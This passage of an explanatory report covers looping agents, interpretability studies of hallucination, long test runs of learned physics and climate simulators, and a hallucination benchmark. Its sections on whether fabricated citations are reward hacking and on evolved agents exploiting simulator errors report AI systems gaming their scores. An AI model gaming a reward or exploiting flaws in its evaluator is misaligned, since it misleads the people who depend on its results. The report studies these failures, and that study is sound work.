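Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the two other Gemini models in the comparison when it had its full history, but its loop rate was 2.9 times as high with summaries. This figure may exaggerate the effect of summarising, because the researchers compared all runs with a full history against only the runs long enough to need a summary, and a longer run has more chances to contain a repeat.

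Studies of how other recent models fail don't always count loops. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents and sorted the failures into seven categories, including planning errors and forgotten instructions. None of the categories is for loops, but some failures could involve them. In one example, listed as an environment problem, a robot keeps dropping a block because its gripper fails at random, and the agent's further attempts fail because it doesn't check what has changed.

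## Measurements inside models that hallucinate

Researchers measured unusually high attention to repeated text in looping models but couldn't tell whether it kept the loop going. Similarly, when researchers find activity inside a model that accompanies false answers, they can't tell from that alone whether it causes those answers. In some studies, they have also changed the activity to see whether the answers change too.

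### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Neurons, small units that each output one number, process the information at a single token. Anyone with the model's weights can record all this activity.

The simplest way to read a model's internal activity is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict properties such as whether an answer is false. Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, which in this case is the chance that it rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

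A probe's high score doesn't show that the activity it reads causes the errors. Suppose a model has a neuron that responds to Hungarian names, and it gets Hungarians' birthdays wrong more often because its training text contains less about them. A probe could use this neuron to predict errors, but switching the neuron off wouldn't give the model the missing birthdays.

An intervention tests for cause. Researchers keep the prompt the same, change part of the activity while the model runs, and compare the answers. They can multiply a neuron's output by zero, or add a chosen direction $d$ to a token's list of numbers $x$:

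$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so the test needs a comparison with random changes of the same size. Even then, a strong intervention may push the model into states that never occur in normal use. It shows what the activity can do, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary answer.

### Names that a model recognises

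A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one concept.

They asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then compared how often it was active on the two groups:

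$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and picked the top one, so that it couldn't be a signal for unfamiliar films alone. In the version with 2 billion weights, this feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a matching feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

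They then intervened in the chat version of the model as it answered 100 questions about unknown names, using ten random features for comparison. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse one about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" feature's direction. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a fictional player named Wilson Brown.

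The features came from the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, so post-training seems to have reused an existing signal for refusal. The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the position where the model produces its answer, and adding the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even a well-known one.

These additions were large, about twice the size of the activity they were added to. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

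### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features, traced how the features influenced one another on particular prompts, and tested the results by intervening in the real model.

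The researchers gave Haiku the start of a sentence about the sport that a Michael Batkin plays, with no chat formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it was sorry but had no record of him. The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat, and that features for familiar names and known answers switch the group off. Michael Jordan's name switches it off, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

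The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this explanation. With the "known answer" features turned up, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. With the same features turned down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features didn't make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

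One of their examples helps explain why models invent references even though published titles appear in many places, a question the birthday proof left open. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model refuse. Apparently, recognising the name had suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. On this account, models can be more likely to invent answers about half-familiar subjects than about unknown ones.

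These are individual cases and a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for single neurons instead of features. They put trivia questions to six open models, ten times each, and for each model kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A probe then learned to detect the wrong answers from each neuron's share of its layer's output. The training added a penalty,

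$$\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight that the probe gives to neuron $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes most of the weights to zero. Between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 remained, and the researchers named them H-neurons.

On new trivia answers, probes using H-neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, the H-neuron probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 43% of the time, compared with 51% with random neurons. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that H-neurons did better in every setting.

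Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' output by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply at the expense of the truth. That is plausible, but none of the four tests used ordinary factual questions like those that identified the neurons, so the intervention links the neurons more directly to compliance than to factual errors such as false birthdays.

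In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran interventions using trivia questions. Their probe for Gemma 3 4B selected nine of the model's 348,160 neurons.

| Change to Gemma 3 4B | Trivia answers judged correct |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| H-neurons switched off | 47.2% |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% |

Switching off the supposed hallucination neurons made the model slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues count this as a confirmed causal effect, but their significance test compares the altered model with the unaltered one, and switching off random neurons produced more than half of the same drop. They acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain the result. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so the score couldn't show whether refusals had replaced false answers.

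The neurons aren't unique either. When several neurons have nearly the same activity, which of them the probe selects is arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that weren't selected. When the researchers resampled the training data and selected again, two selections shared on average only 45 to 69% of their combined neurons. An H-neuron is therefore better understood as one of a larger group of similar neurons than as the place where hallucination happens.

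### New topics and other models

Hallucination doesn't seem to have a single internal signature, since probes trained to detect it in one subject work poorly on others. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this with five open models and six subjects, including law, finance, moral reasoning and security flaws in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 on a different one, which is not much better than guessing.

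Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between three collections of factual questions:

| Probe trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedicine | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Web searches | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

*AUROC for Gemma 3 4B.*

The average falls from 0.83 on the probe's own collection to 0.73 on the others. The biomedical probe was nearly perfect on its own collection and poor on the others, so it probably relied partly on something peculiar to the biomedical questions. All three collections ask for facts, whereas a mistake about a moral question or a piece of code needn't involve a missing fact, which may be why Vaddi and Vaddi saw a steeper drop. A developer would have to check a detector on each new subject before relying on it.

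Some of these findings have been tested on more models than others. Gao and colleagues covered three model families with up to 70 billion weights, but the retest by Cavus and colleagues used only Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The default refusal was found in a single commercial model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to the model's internals.

### Fake citations and the incentive to guess

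A model may invent a reference because it doesn't know a real one, or because training has favoured answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

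The 900 questions cover American case law, science and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure works with fewer than 50 citations, and a third have no correct source because they ask about something that doesn't exist. A model is unlikely to have memorised the obscure works, so it can't supply a correct reference for either of the last two groups. If ignorance alone explained fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both. Naboulsi expected that if training rewards fabrication, the two would differ, with post-training raising fabrication most on the obscure works.

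| What the study tested | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | Fabrication rises most for obscure real works | Not found |
| A request for citations | It raises fabrication more after post-training | Found |
| Internal activity | A probe detects fabricated citations | Planned 70-billion-weight model not tested; mixed result in a smaller one |
| A naive scorer | It prefers the answers of post-trained models | Found, because they cite more |

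For the first test, Naboulsi compared twelve versions of three open models, from the base model to the final release. The estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7% on obscure works, but it rose about as much on well-known works. Adding three more models gave the study a better chance of detecting the predicted larger rise on obscure works, but the estimated rise was then slightly larger on well-known works.

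The comparison may be less decisive than it looks. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the same feature responded to invented names and to real names that the model didn't recognize. If a model can't distinguish an obscure court case from a nonexistent one, it will respond to both in the same way, whether or not training has rewarded guessing.

Most of the rise had happened by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which the models imitate example answers and receive no rewards. Rewards in the later stages therefore can't explain most of the increase, although the example answers may have come from models trained with rewards. Only 5 to 21% of the base models' answers contained any citation, compared with 76 to 84% for the final versions, so the base models' low rate doesn't show that they were more careful.

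The second test changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34% to 74%, while the rate of the base models fell from 9% to 1%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained rate only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the effect. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, responded like the post-trained models, and its rate rose from 48% to 72%. Naboulsi accepts that instruction-following could explain the result, since a model that has learned to follow instructions supplies two references when the user asks for two.

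The naive scorer, a simple program that never checked whether a source existed, learned to distinguish post-trained models' answers from base models' answers by their citations. It picked the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a model family it hadn't seen, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward based on such a score would favour answers with more citations, but the study doesn't show that any of these models were trained with one.

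The fabrication rates are uncertain. Another language model judged many of the citations, and in a hand-checked sample it caught 78% of the fabricated ones. Naboulsi did all the checking alone. Partway through the study, the judging model also began labeling citations as fabricated more readily, though follow-up tests found no clear sign that this distorted the main comparisons.

The test of internal activity used a compressed copy of a model with 8 billion weights because the planned model didn't fit on the available computer. A probe trained on general true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.947 on new general statements but only 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. A measure of each question's difficulty scored only about 0.5, so the probe wasn't just detecting difficult questions.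 It could still have detected the subject area, since the judge accepted legal citations far more often than medical ones. That alone would probably not produce such a high score, though. Naboulsi didn't test whether changing the activity that the probe reads would make the model invent fewer references.

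## Long test runs of learned simulators

The measurements inside language models concern one answer at a time. Testing single predictions is much less informative for a learned simulator, because its users need hundreds of thousands of predictions in a row, each starting from the previous one. Researchers therefore also run these simulators continuously, record how long they run before failing, and compare the results with the real system or a trusted simulation.

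### Simulating molecules and the atmosphere

A force field is a function that gives the force on every atom from the positions of all the atoms. The model in the liquid copper simulations was a learned force field, trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. At each step, a molecular dynamics program applies Newton's second law to every atom $i$, with mass $m_i$, position $x_i$ and force $F_i$:

$$\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2} = \frac{F_i(x_1,\dots,x_N)}{m_i}$$

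Each step is so short that simulating 300 picoseconds, less than a billionth of a second, can take 600,000 steps. Chemists want averages, such as the usual distance between atoms or the speed at which they spread through a liquid, and rarely need the exact path of each atom.

A general circulation model, the standard tool of climate science, divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves equations for wind, temperature and pressure. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so the program can only approximate their effects. A hybrid model uses a neural network for this approximation and hand-written equations for the rest. Some newer weather models consist entirely of a neural network.

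Climate researchers call a test of the network's individual predictions an offline test. In an online test, the network runs as part of the whole simulation, so its errors change its later inputs.

### Accurate forces and short runs

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Forces are not Enough*, compared nine learned force fields both ways. For each of four small molecules, they trained every model on 9,500 arrangements of the atoms and measured its force error on 10,000 others. They then started five runs of 600,000 steps and counted a run as failed once any bond was more than 0.5 ångström from its normal length. For liquid water, they checked the distances between atoms instead. Six of the models show how poorly the two tests agreed:

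| Model | Force error, naphthalene | Picoseconds survived (of 300) | Force error, water | Picoseconds survived (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP | 1.1 | 300 | 1.5 | 500 |
| GemNet-T | 1.5 | 8 | 0.7 | 25 |
| SphereNet | 1.5 | 6 | 16.1 | 500 |
| PaiNN | 3.8 | 300 | 5.1 | 12 |
| DeepPot-SE | 13.4 | 246 | 5.8 | 247 |
| SchNet | 22.5 | 18 | 9.5 | 232 |

*Force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström; survival times are averages of five runs.*

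GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine models on water, yet its runs lasted an average of 25 picoseconds. On naphthalene, DeepPot-SE had about nine times GemNet-T's force error, but its runs lasted 30 times as long. NequIP was both accurate and stable, but nobody could have predicted from the force errors that it would finish its runs and GemNet-T would not.

A model with a low average error can still make rare but disastrous errors. Suppose a force field is badly wrong about one arrangement of atoms in 100,000. A test on 10,000 arrangements has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a run of 600,000 steps would include about six if its steps were independent. One extreme force may be enough to push the atoms into arrangements that are absent from the model's training data.

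In the collapses that Fu and colleagues examined, a run proceeds normally for a long time, then a few atoms in one place take up an impossible arrangement. The model predicts very large forces for them, these forces disturb the neighbouring atoms, and the disorder quickly spreads through the whole system. The bound on rollout errors doesn't cover this kind of collapse.

Taking smaller time steps did not make GemNet-T's water simulations more stable, which suggests that the problem was the forces it predicted, not the method of moving the atoms. GemNet-T also still failed when its training data for water grew from 1,000 arrangements of atoms to 90,000. All of these came from a single simulation at a steady 300 K, so the added ones mostly showed the same ordinary conditions. DeepPot-SE did improve with more data, and with 90,000 arrangements it matched NequIP's results at more than 20 times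 the speed.

### Does a force field have to conserve energy?

GemNet-T predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and derives the forces from the slope of that energy. A related model, GemNet-dT, predicts the forces directly, which is faster. But directly predicted forces need not be consistent with any energy, so an atom might gain energy each time it travels round a loop.

Fu and colleagues tested GemNet-T and GemNet-dT on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with some of the flexibility of a protein. GemNet-T finished all six runs of 2.5 million steps, while GemNet-dT failed almost at once in all six, although its force error was slightly lower. The team takes this as a sign that conserving energy, as GemNet-T does, strongly stabilises a simulation.

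Their other results make this less certain. GemNet-dT lasted longer than GemNet-T on all four small molecules, and both finished every run of a solid battery material. Conserving energy may matter more for some systems than others, or some other difference between the two models may affect their stability.

### Force fields for the whole periodic table

Developers later built "universal" force fields, which chemists can apply to almost any material without training a new model. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on about 1,500 minerals, including some at extreme temperatures and pressures. Each run was meant to last 50 picoseconds.

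ORB and MatterSim succeeded on every mineral, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on over 85%. The other two, MACE and SevenNet, succeeded on about 95% of the minerals under extreme conditions but only about 75% of those with disordered compositions, in which the same position in the crystal may hold different elements or be empty. The training data contained few such crystals.

Mannan and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it crashed, or if it finished but its predicted properties were wrong by more than 100%. They reached the same conclusions, including the same ranking, with looser limits of up to 500%. The accuracy figures cover only the successful runs, which for CHGNet and M3GNet means a small minority of the minerals. Even on those minerals, the two models' average errors exceeded 10%.

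The errors in energy and force at the start of a run poorly predicted whether it would fail, and the researchers found no other clear warning signs.

### Why fine detail matters in weather models

A weather map contains patterns of many sizes, from waves that span an ocean to small swirls. Scientists can separate these by wavenumber, the number of waves that fit around a circle of latitude, so fine detail has a high wavenumber. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns easily and fine detail slowly or badly, which is called spectral bias.

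In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (2023), Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh argue that this bias is why weather models become unstable or drift. They repeat a derivation for a simple network with one hidden layer, in which the gradient of the loss at wavenumber $k$ is roughly proportional to

$$A(k)\,e^{-|\pi k/2w|}$$

where $A(k)$ is the size of the remaining error at that wavenumber and $w$ is a weight in the hidden layer. Both factors are small for fine detail. In the simplified atmosphere that they studied, the largest patterns had about a million times the power of the smallest, so getting the smallest completely wrong barely affects the loss. The exponential shrinks the gradient further. With $w=1$, it is 0.21 at wavenumber 1 and about 0.00000015 at wavenumber 10.

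But with $w=10$, the value at wavenumber 10 is also 0.21. The formula therefore describes how slowly a network with small weights learns fine detail, but doesn't show that the network can't learn it.

In a turbulent fluid, patterns of different sizes interact, so a model's errors in small swirls gradually change the large waves. If the model makes the fine detail too weak, its weather becomes too smooth and may drift, and if it makes the detail too strong, the simulation can blow up. The usual accuracy scores depend mostly on the large patterns, so a model can get excellent scores on a ten-day forecast and still fail within months.

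Forecasts may also lack detail because the network was trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurry forecasts even when the network could represent fine detail perfectly. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km north or 100 km south of a city. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-strength storm in both places, which will never happen.

An experiment with NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, supports this explanation. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues normally train the model with a loss that also rewards the right amount of detail at each scale. When they used ordinary squared error instead, the forecasts became several per cent more accurate, but the detail deteriorated as the simulation went on. So the choice of loss must cause at least some of the problem.

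### Correcting the fine detail

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a remedy called FouRKS from three parts. One is a penalty during training for errors in fine detail. Another is the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of solving equations that evaluates the network four times per step. The last is a correction during the simulation itself. Every two days, the program adjusts the network's last two layers until the fine detail in its output is as strong as it was on average in the training data. They tested the parts on the simplified atmosphere:

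| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Original network | Accurate at first, unphysical after about 100 days |
| Runge–Kutta steps | Slower error growth for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| Penalty for errors in fine detail | Right detail after one step, but faster error growth than in the original |
| Penalty and Runge–Kutta steps | Stable for about 30 days, unphysical by day 60 |
| All three parts | Stable, with accurate averages over 300,000 days |

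The penalty corrected the fine detail in a single prediction, as intended, but on its own it made the long run worse. Spectral bias in single predictions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers go too far in calling it a universal cause. They also acknowledge an exception that they don't explain. The weather model GraphCast blew up although its spectral bias stayed constant during the run.

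The repeated correction seems essential, at least in this setting. It also makes one test less informative. When a version trained on real weather data had run for ten simulated years, the strength of its fine detail still matched the data, but the program had been imposing that match every two days. The averages of the large-scale flow are better evidence because the program didn't correct them directly.

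### How a climate run crashes

Kochkov and colleagues started 37 two-year runs of NeuralGCM from different dates, and 35 finished. In one run that crashed, the simulated temperatures still looked realistic on day 388. The next day, the temperature near the surface began to change unrealistically fast in one area of the southern Indian Ocean. By day 392, the disturbance had spread across the whole ocean. The molecular simulations failed in a similar way, with a local fault that spread after a long normal period.

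A simulator that rarely crashes in two-year runs may still crash often in longer ones. If 5% of two-year runs crash and the risk stays constant, only about 36% of 40-year runs will finish. A coarser version of NeuralGCM did somewhat better, finishing 22 of 37 runs of that length (about 59%).

In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), Yuval, Langmore and colleagues traced some of the crashes to a slow drift in the average surface pressure. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above, so its global average should stay nearly constant. The drift also appeared when they ran the hand-written equations over realistic mountains without a neural network, so the trained part of a hybrid model isn't necessarily the cause.

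The new model lets the network adjust the surface pressure but holds its global average constant. It also removes a source of randomness from the step that prepares the starting state. After these changes, all 37 runs in one set lasted 20 years, and 731 of 732 runs in another lasted 22 years.

This success partly depends on the random seed. Yuval and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their seed, found that some remained stable for much longer than others, and kept the most stable one. The 731 completed runs are strong evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about what another team would get by training a single model the same way.

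### Too much water in the air

Other hybrid models crash because of water vapour. In *CondensNet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied networks that replace a computationally intensive simulation of clouds inside each grid cell. One run failed on day 107, at step 5,105. The atmosphere's total energy and water vapour had surged together, most noticeably at heights of about 12 km and above.

Air can hold only a limited amount of water vapour before the excess condenses into cloud. The network's training examples stayed within this limit, but nothing forced its output to do so. Once the simulated air exceeded the limit, every later prediction started from a state unlike those in the training data.

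Wang and colleagues argue that mechanical corrections, such as cutting off excess vapour at each step, often leave the amount of water wrong. They instead added a second network that learns from the detailed cloud simulation how to correct the first network when condensation should occur. With this addition, six model configurations that had crashed all ran for ten years without further tuning.

Repairing six crashing models is better evidence of a cause than observing that vapour rises before a crash, since the rise could be a symptom. But the repairs don't prove that excess vapour started each crash. They may interrupt a chain of errors that began elsewhere, and the second network may also improve the predictions in other ways.

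Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) also needed physical limits in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*. They trained a network to predict how water changes between vapour, cloud, rain, snow and ice, and put it into the German climate model ICON. An earlier version had done well offline, but they report that this was not enough for stable runs.

One of the limits prevents the network from removing more water than a cell contains. Suppose a cell holds 1 gram of cloud water per kilogram of air, and the network predicts a loss of 0.01 grams per second. Without the limit, the cell would lose 3 grams over a five-minute step and end up with minus 2. The training data contains no negative amounts of water, so the network's next predictions may be even worse. With such limits and more careful selection of training data, the model ran stably for ten years.

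Enforcing physical limits doesn't always make a simulator more stable. Yuval and colleagues tested a variant of NeuralGCM that sometimes produced negative rainfall. Preventing this made the model less stable, so they left the negative values in. A limit keeps one variable in its proper range but can upset its balance with the others.

### Training on the states that a run reaches

When a simulator fails in unfamiliar states, one remedy is to add those states to its training data. The liquid copper simulations stopped crashing once the training data included arrangements with atoms closer together. Fu and colleagues also cite another team's GemNet simulations, which became more stable with more training data. That dataset included deliberately distorted molecules, unlike the water data that had failed to help GemNet. Fu and colleagues conclude that the range of arrangements matters more than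 the number.

Active learning automates the process. A program runs the simulator, picks out states where the model's predictions are uncertain, calculates the correct forces for them and retrains the model. This method works for molecules because a quantum-mechanical calculation can supply the forces for almost any arrangement of atoms, even one that hardly ever occurs in nature.

Past weather records can't show what happens after a state that never occurred, such as an atmosphere with an impossible amount of vapour. Developers can instead have the network make several predictions in a row during training, each starting from the last, and compare them with real weather. The network is then trained on its own slightly wrong states and learns to avoid errors that grow.

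NeuralGCM's stability depended heavily on the length of these practice runs. When Kochkov and colleagues trained a version on single one-hour steps, it became unstable within a few days. A version trained on runs of up to 12 hours showed instabilities after about 13 days, and one trained on runs of up to three days could simulate years or decades. Year-long practice runs would not work in the same way, because weather is chaotic. After a few weeks, even an excellent simulator would produce different storms from the real ones, and the loss would penalize it for the difference.

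Training can also put too much emphasis on unusual states. Sarauer and colleagues added to their training data two million extreme examples, such as very rapid changes in rain or ice. When they gave such examples too much weight, the network predicted extreme changes too often, which made the simulation unstable again.

Adding noise during training takes less computation, but it has had mixed results as a substitute. Fu and colleagues cite work in which researchers stabilised simulators by disturbing the training data and teaching the network to undo the disturbance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added noise to the correct answers and saw no benefit. The results may differ because a disturbed starting state gives the network practice in recovering from errors, whereas random noise in the answers mostly averages out.

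### Completed runs with wrong results

A stable simulation can also be inaccurate. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, SphereNet completed every run of liquid water, but its figure for how fast the molecules spread was off by 2.23 units, when the correct value was 2.3. ForceNet completed all its ethanol runs, but its errors in the distances between atoms were larger than those of an old hand-written force field.

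ORB completed every mineral simulation but predicted elasticity very poorly. Mannan and colleagues found errors of over 80% in every measure of stiffness they tested, compared with 20 to 45% for most of the other stable models. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as the atoms move apart, so a model can predict reasonable forces and still get stiffness wrong. ORB predicts forces directly, which may partly explain its errors.

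More training data seems to help models complete runs more than it improves their accuracy. Two newer models with much larger training sets also completed every run, but their average density errors were 5.3% and 6.9%. Mannan and colleagues consider 2 to 3% acceptable for practical use.

Weather models can produce individual maps that look convincing while the averages are wrong. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran Pangu, which predicts a day at a time, for ten simulated years. The simulation stayed stable, but it produced strong average winds high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero.

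The repaired climate models also have errors of this kind. The model by Wang and colleagues reproduced rainfall slightly better than the conventional model it was built on, with a typical error of 0.71 mm per day instead of 0.78. For temperatures near the ground, its error was 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 for the conventional model. These figures measure agreement with the detailed simulation that supplied the training data, and that simulation also has errors. Sarauer and colleagues report that their network has not yet reduced ICON's long-term errors.

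Published averages can also leave out the failures. Kochkov and colleagues based their analysis of 40-year climate trends on the 22 runs that finished. If the other 15 were already drifting before they crashed, excluding them makes the model look better than it is.

### A warmer climate

All 22 of these runs reproduced the warming of recent decades, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers supplied the observed sea surface temperatures throughout. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, so much of the warming was already in the input.

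Kochkov and colleagues tested NeuralGCM in warmer conditions by raising the sea temperatures. With an increase of one or two degrees, the model showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect. With an increase of four degrees, its response no longer matched expectations. The simulated climate also drifted in a way that the sea temperatures did not explain.

The model had trained only on past weather and didn't receive greenhouse gas concentrations as an input, so it had no direct way to represent their effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own model. They could train it further on conventional climate models' simulations of the future, but it would then learn those models' errors. Their correction for fine detail might also cause a problem, because it would keep pulling the simulated weather towards the patterns of the old climate.

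Conventional climate models can't be checked against future observations either, but they calculate the effect of greenhouse gases from physical laws that will still apply in a warmer world. A network has only the relationships it learned from past data, and a stable 40-year run under past conditions doesn't test whether those relationships will hold in a warmer climate.

### Agents that exploit a simulator

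The simulators described so far reached bad states by accident. An agent trained inside a simulator can steer it into such states systematically, because training reinforces any behavior that earns a high score, including exploiting errors in the simulated physics.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes several cases in which evolved solutions exploited simulator errors. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated their motion in short steps, and the small errors in each step added up when a body part moved very quickly. Creatures that twitched small parts of their bodies gained energy from these errors and swam unrealistically fast.

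In another case, students entered programs in a contest of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. Most used ordinary search methods, but one entry was an evolved neural network, which won by placing its marks extremely far away. The opposing programs ran out of memory when they tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include the new mark, and they crashed, which counted as a loss.

A search for high scores finds such flaws even when they are rare, for the same reason that the best of many training variants looks better than it is. If a simulator misjudges 1,000 equally good policies by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring one will appear about 3.2 points too good, and a larger search will usually find a larger error.

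Learned simulators are especially vulnerable to this because their errors tend to be largest outside the training distribution, where an agent is free to go. A low average error on recorded data gives little protection, because the agent doesn't choose its actions at random from the recording. Developers can test a policy in a second simulator with different flaws, or in the real world where that is safe.

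Researchers can also end any run that breaks a physical rule, much as Fu and colleagues did when a bond became too long. A limit on the braking force would have ruled out the perfect aircraft landings. For Sims's swimmers, a program would have needed to compare the energy they gained with the energy their movements supplied.

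## Tests that count hallucinations

A learned simulator either finishes its run or crashes, so researchers can count its crashes fairly easily. To count a language model's hallucinations, they first have to choose questions, find the right answers and decide how to score a model that declines to answer. That scoring choice can reverse the ranking of two models even when their answers stay the same.

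### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 took facts from authoritative sources and turned them into questions, each with one short answer. It removed ambiguous questions and used the answers of several leading models to keep the set difficult. In one question, the model must give the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place.

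The model has no access to search or documents. Its instructions ask for the answer alone, and add that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstentions ($a$). The two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

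A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention or partial answer counts as zero. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The share of its answers that are false is lower, at 10 out of 70, or about 14%.

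At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The wrong answers and the last three net scores in this table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
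| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more often instead of declining to answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still scored below zero because it answered so few questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth, but every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

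Among open-weight models, larger ones gave more right answers but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Accuracy and how often a model abstains can also change separately from one version to the next. In the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, for a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% correctly and 22% incorrectly, for a net score of 33.

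### The latest scores

By autumn 2026, leading models could answer many of the original questions. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

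At the start of November, a different model led each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

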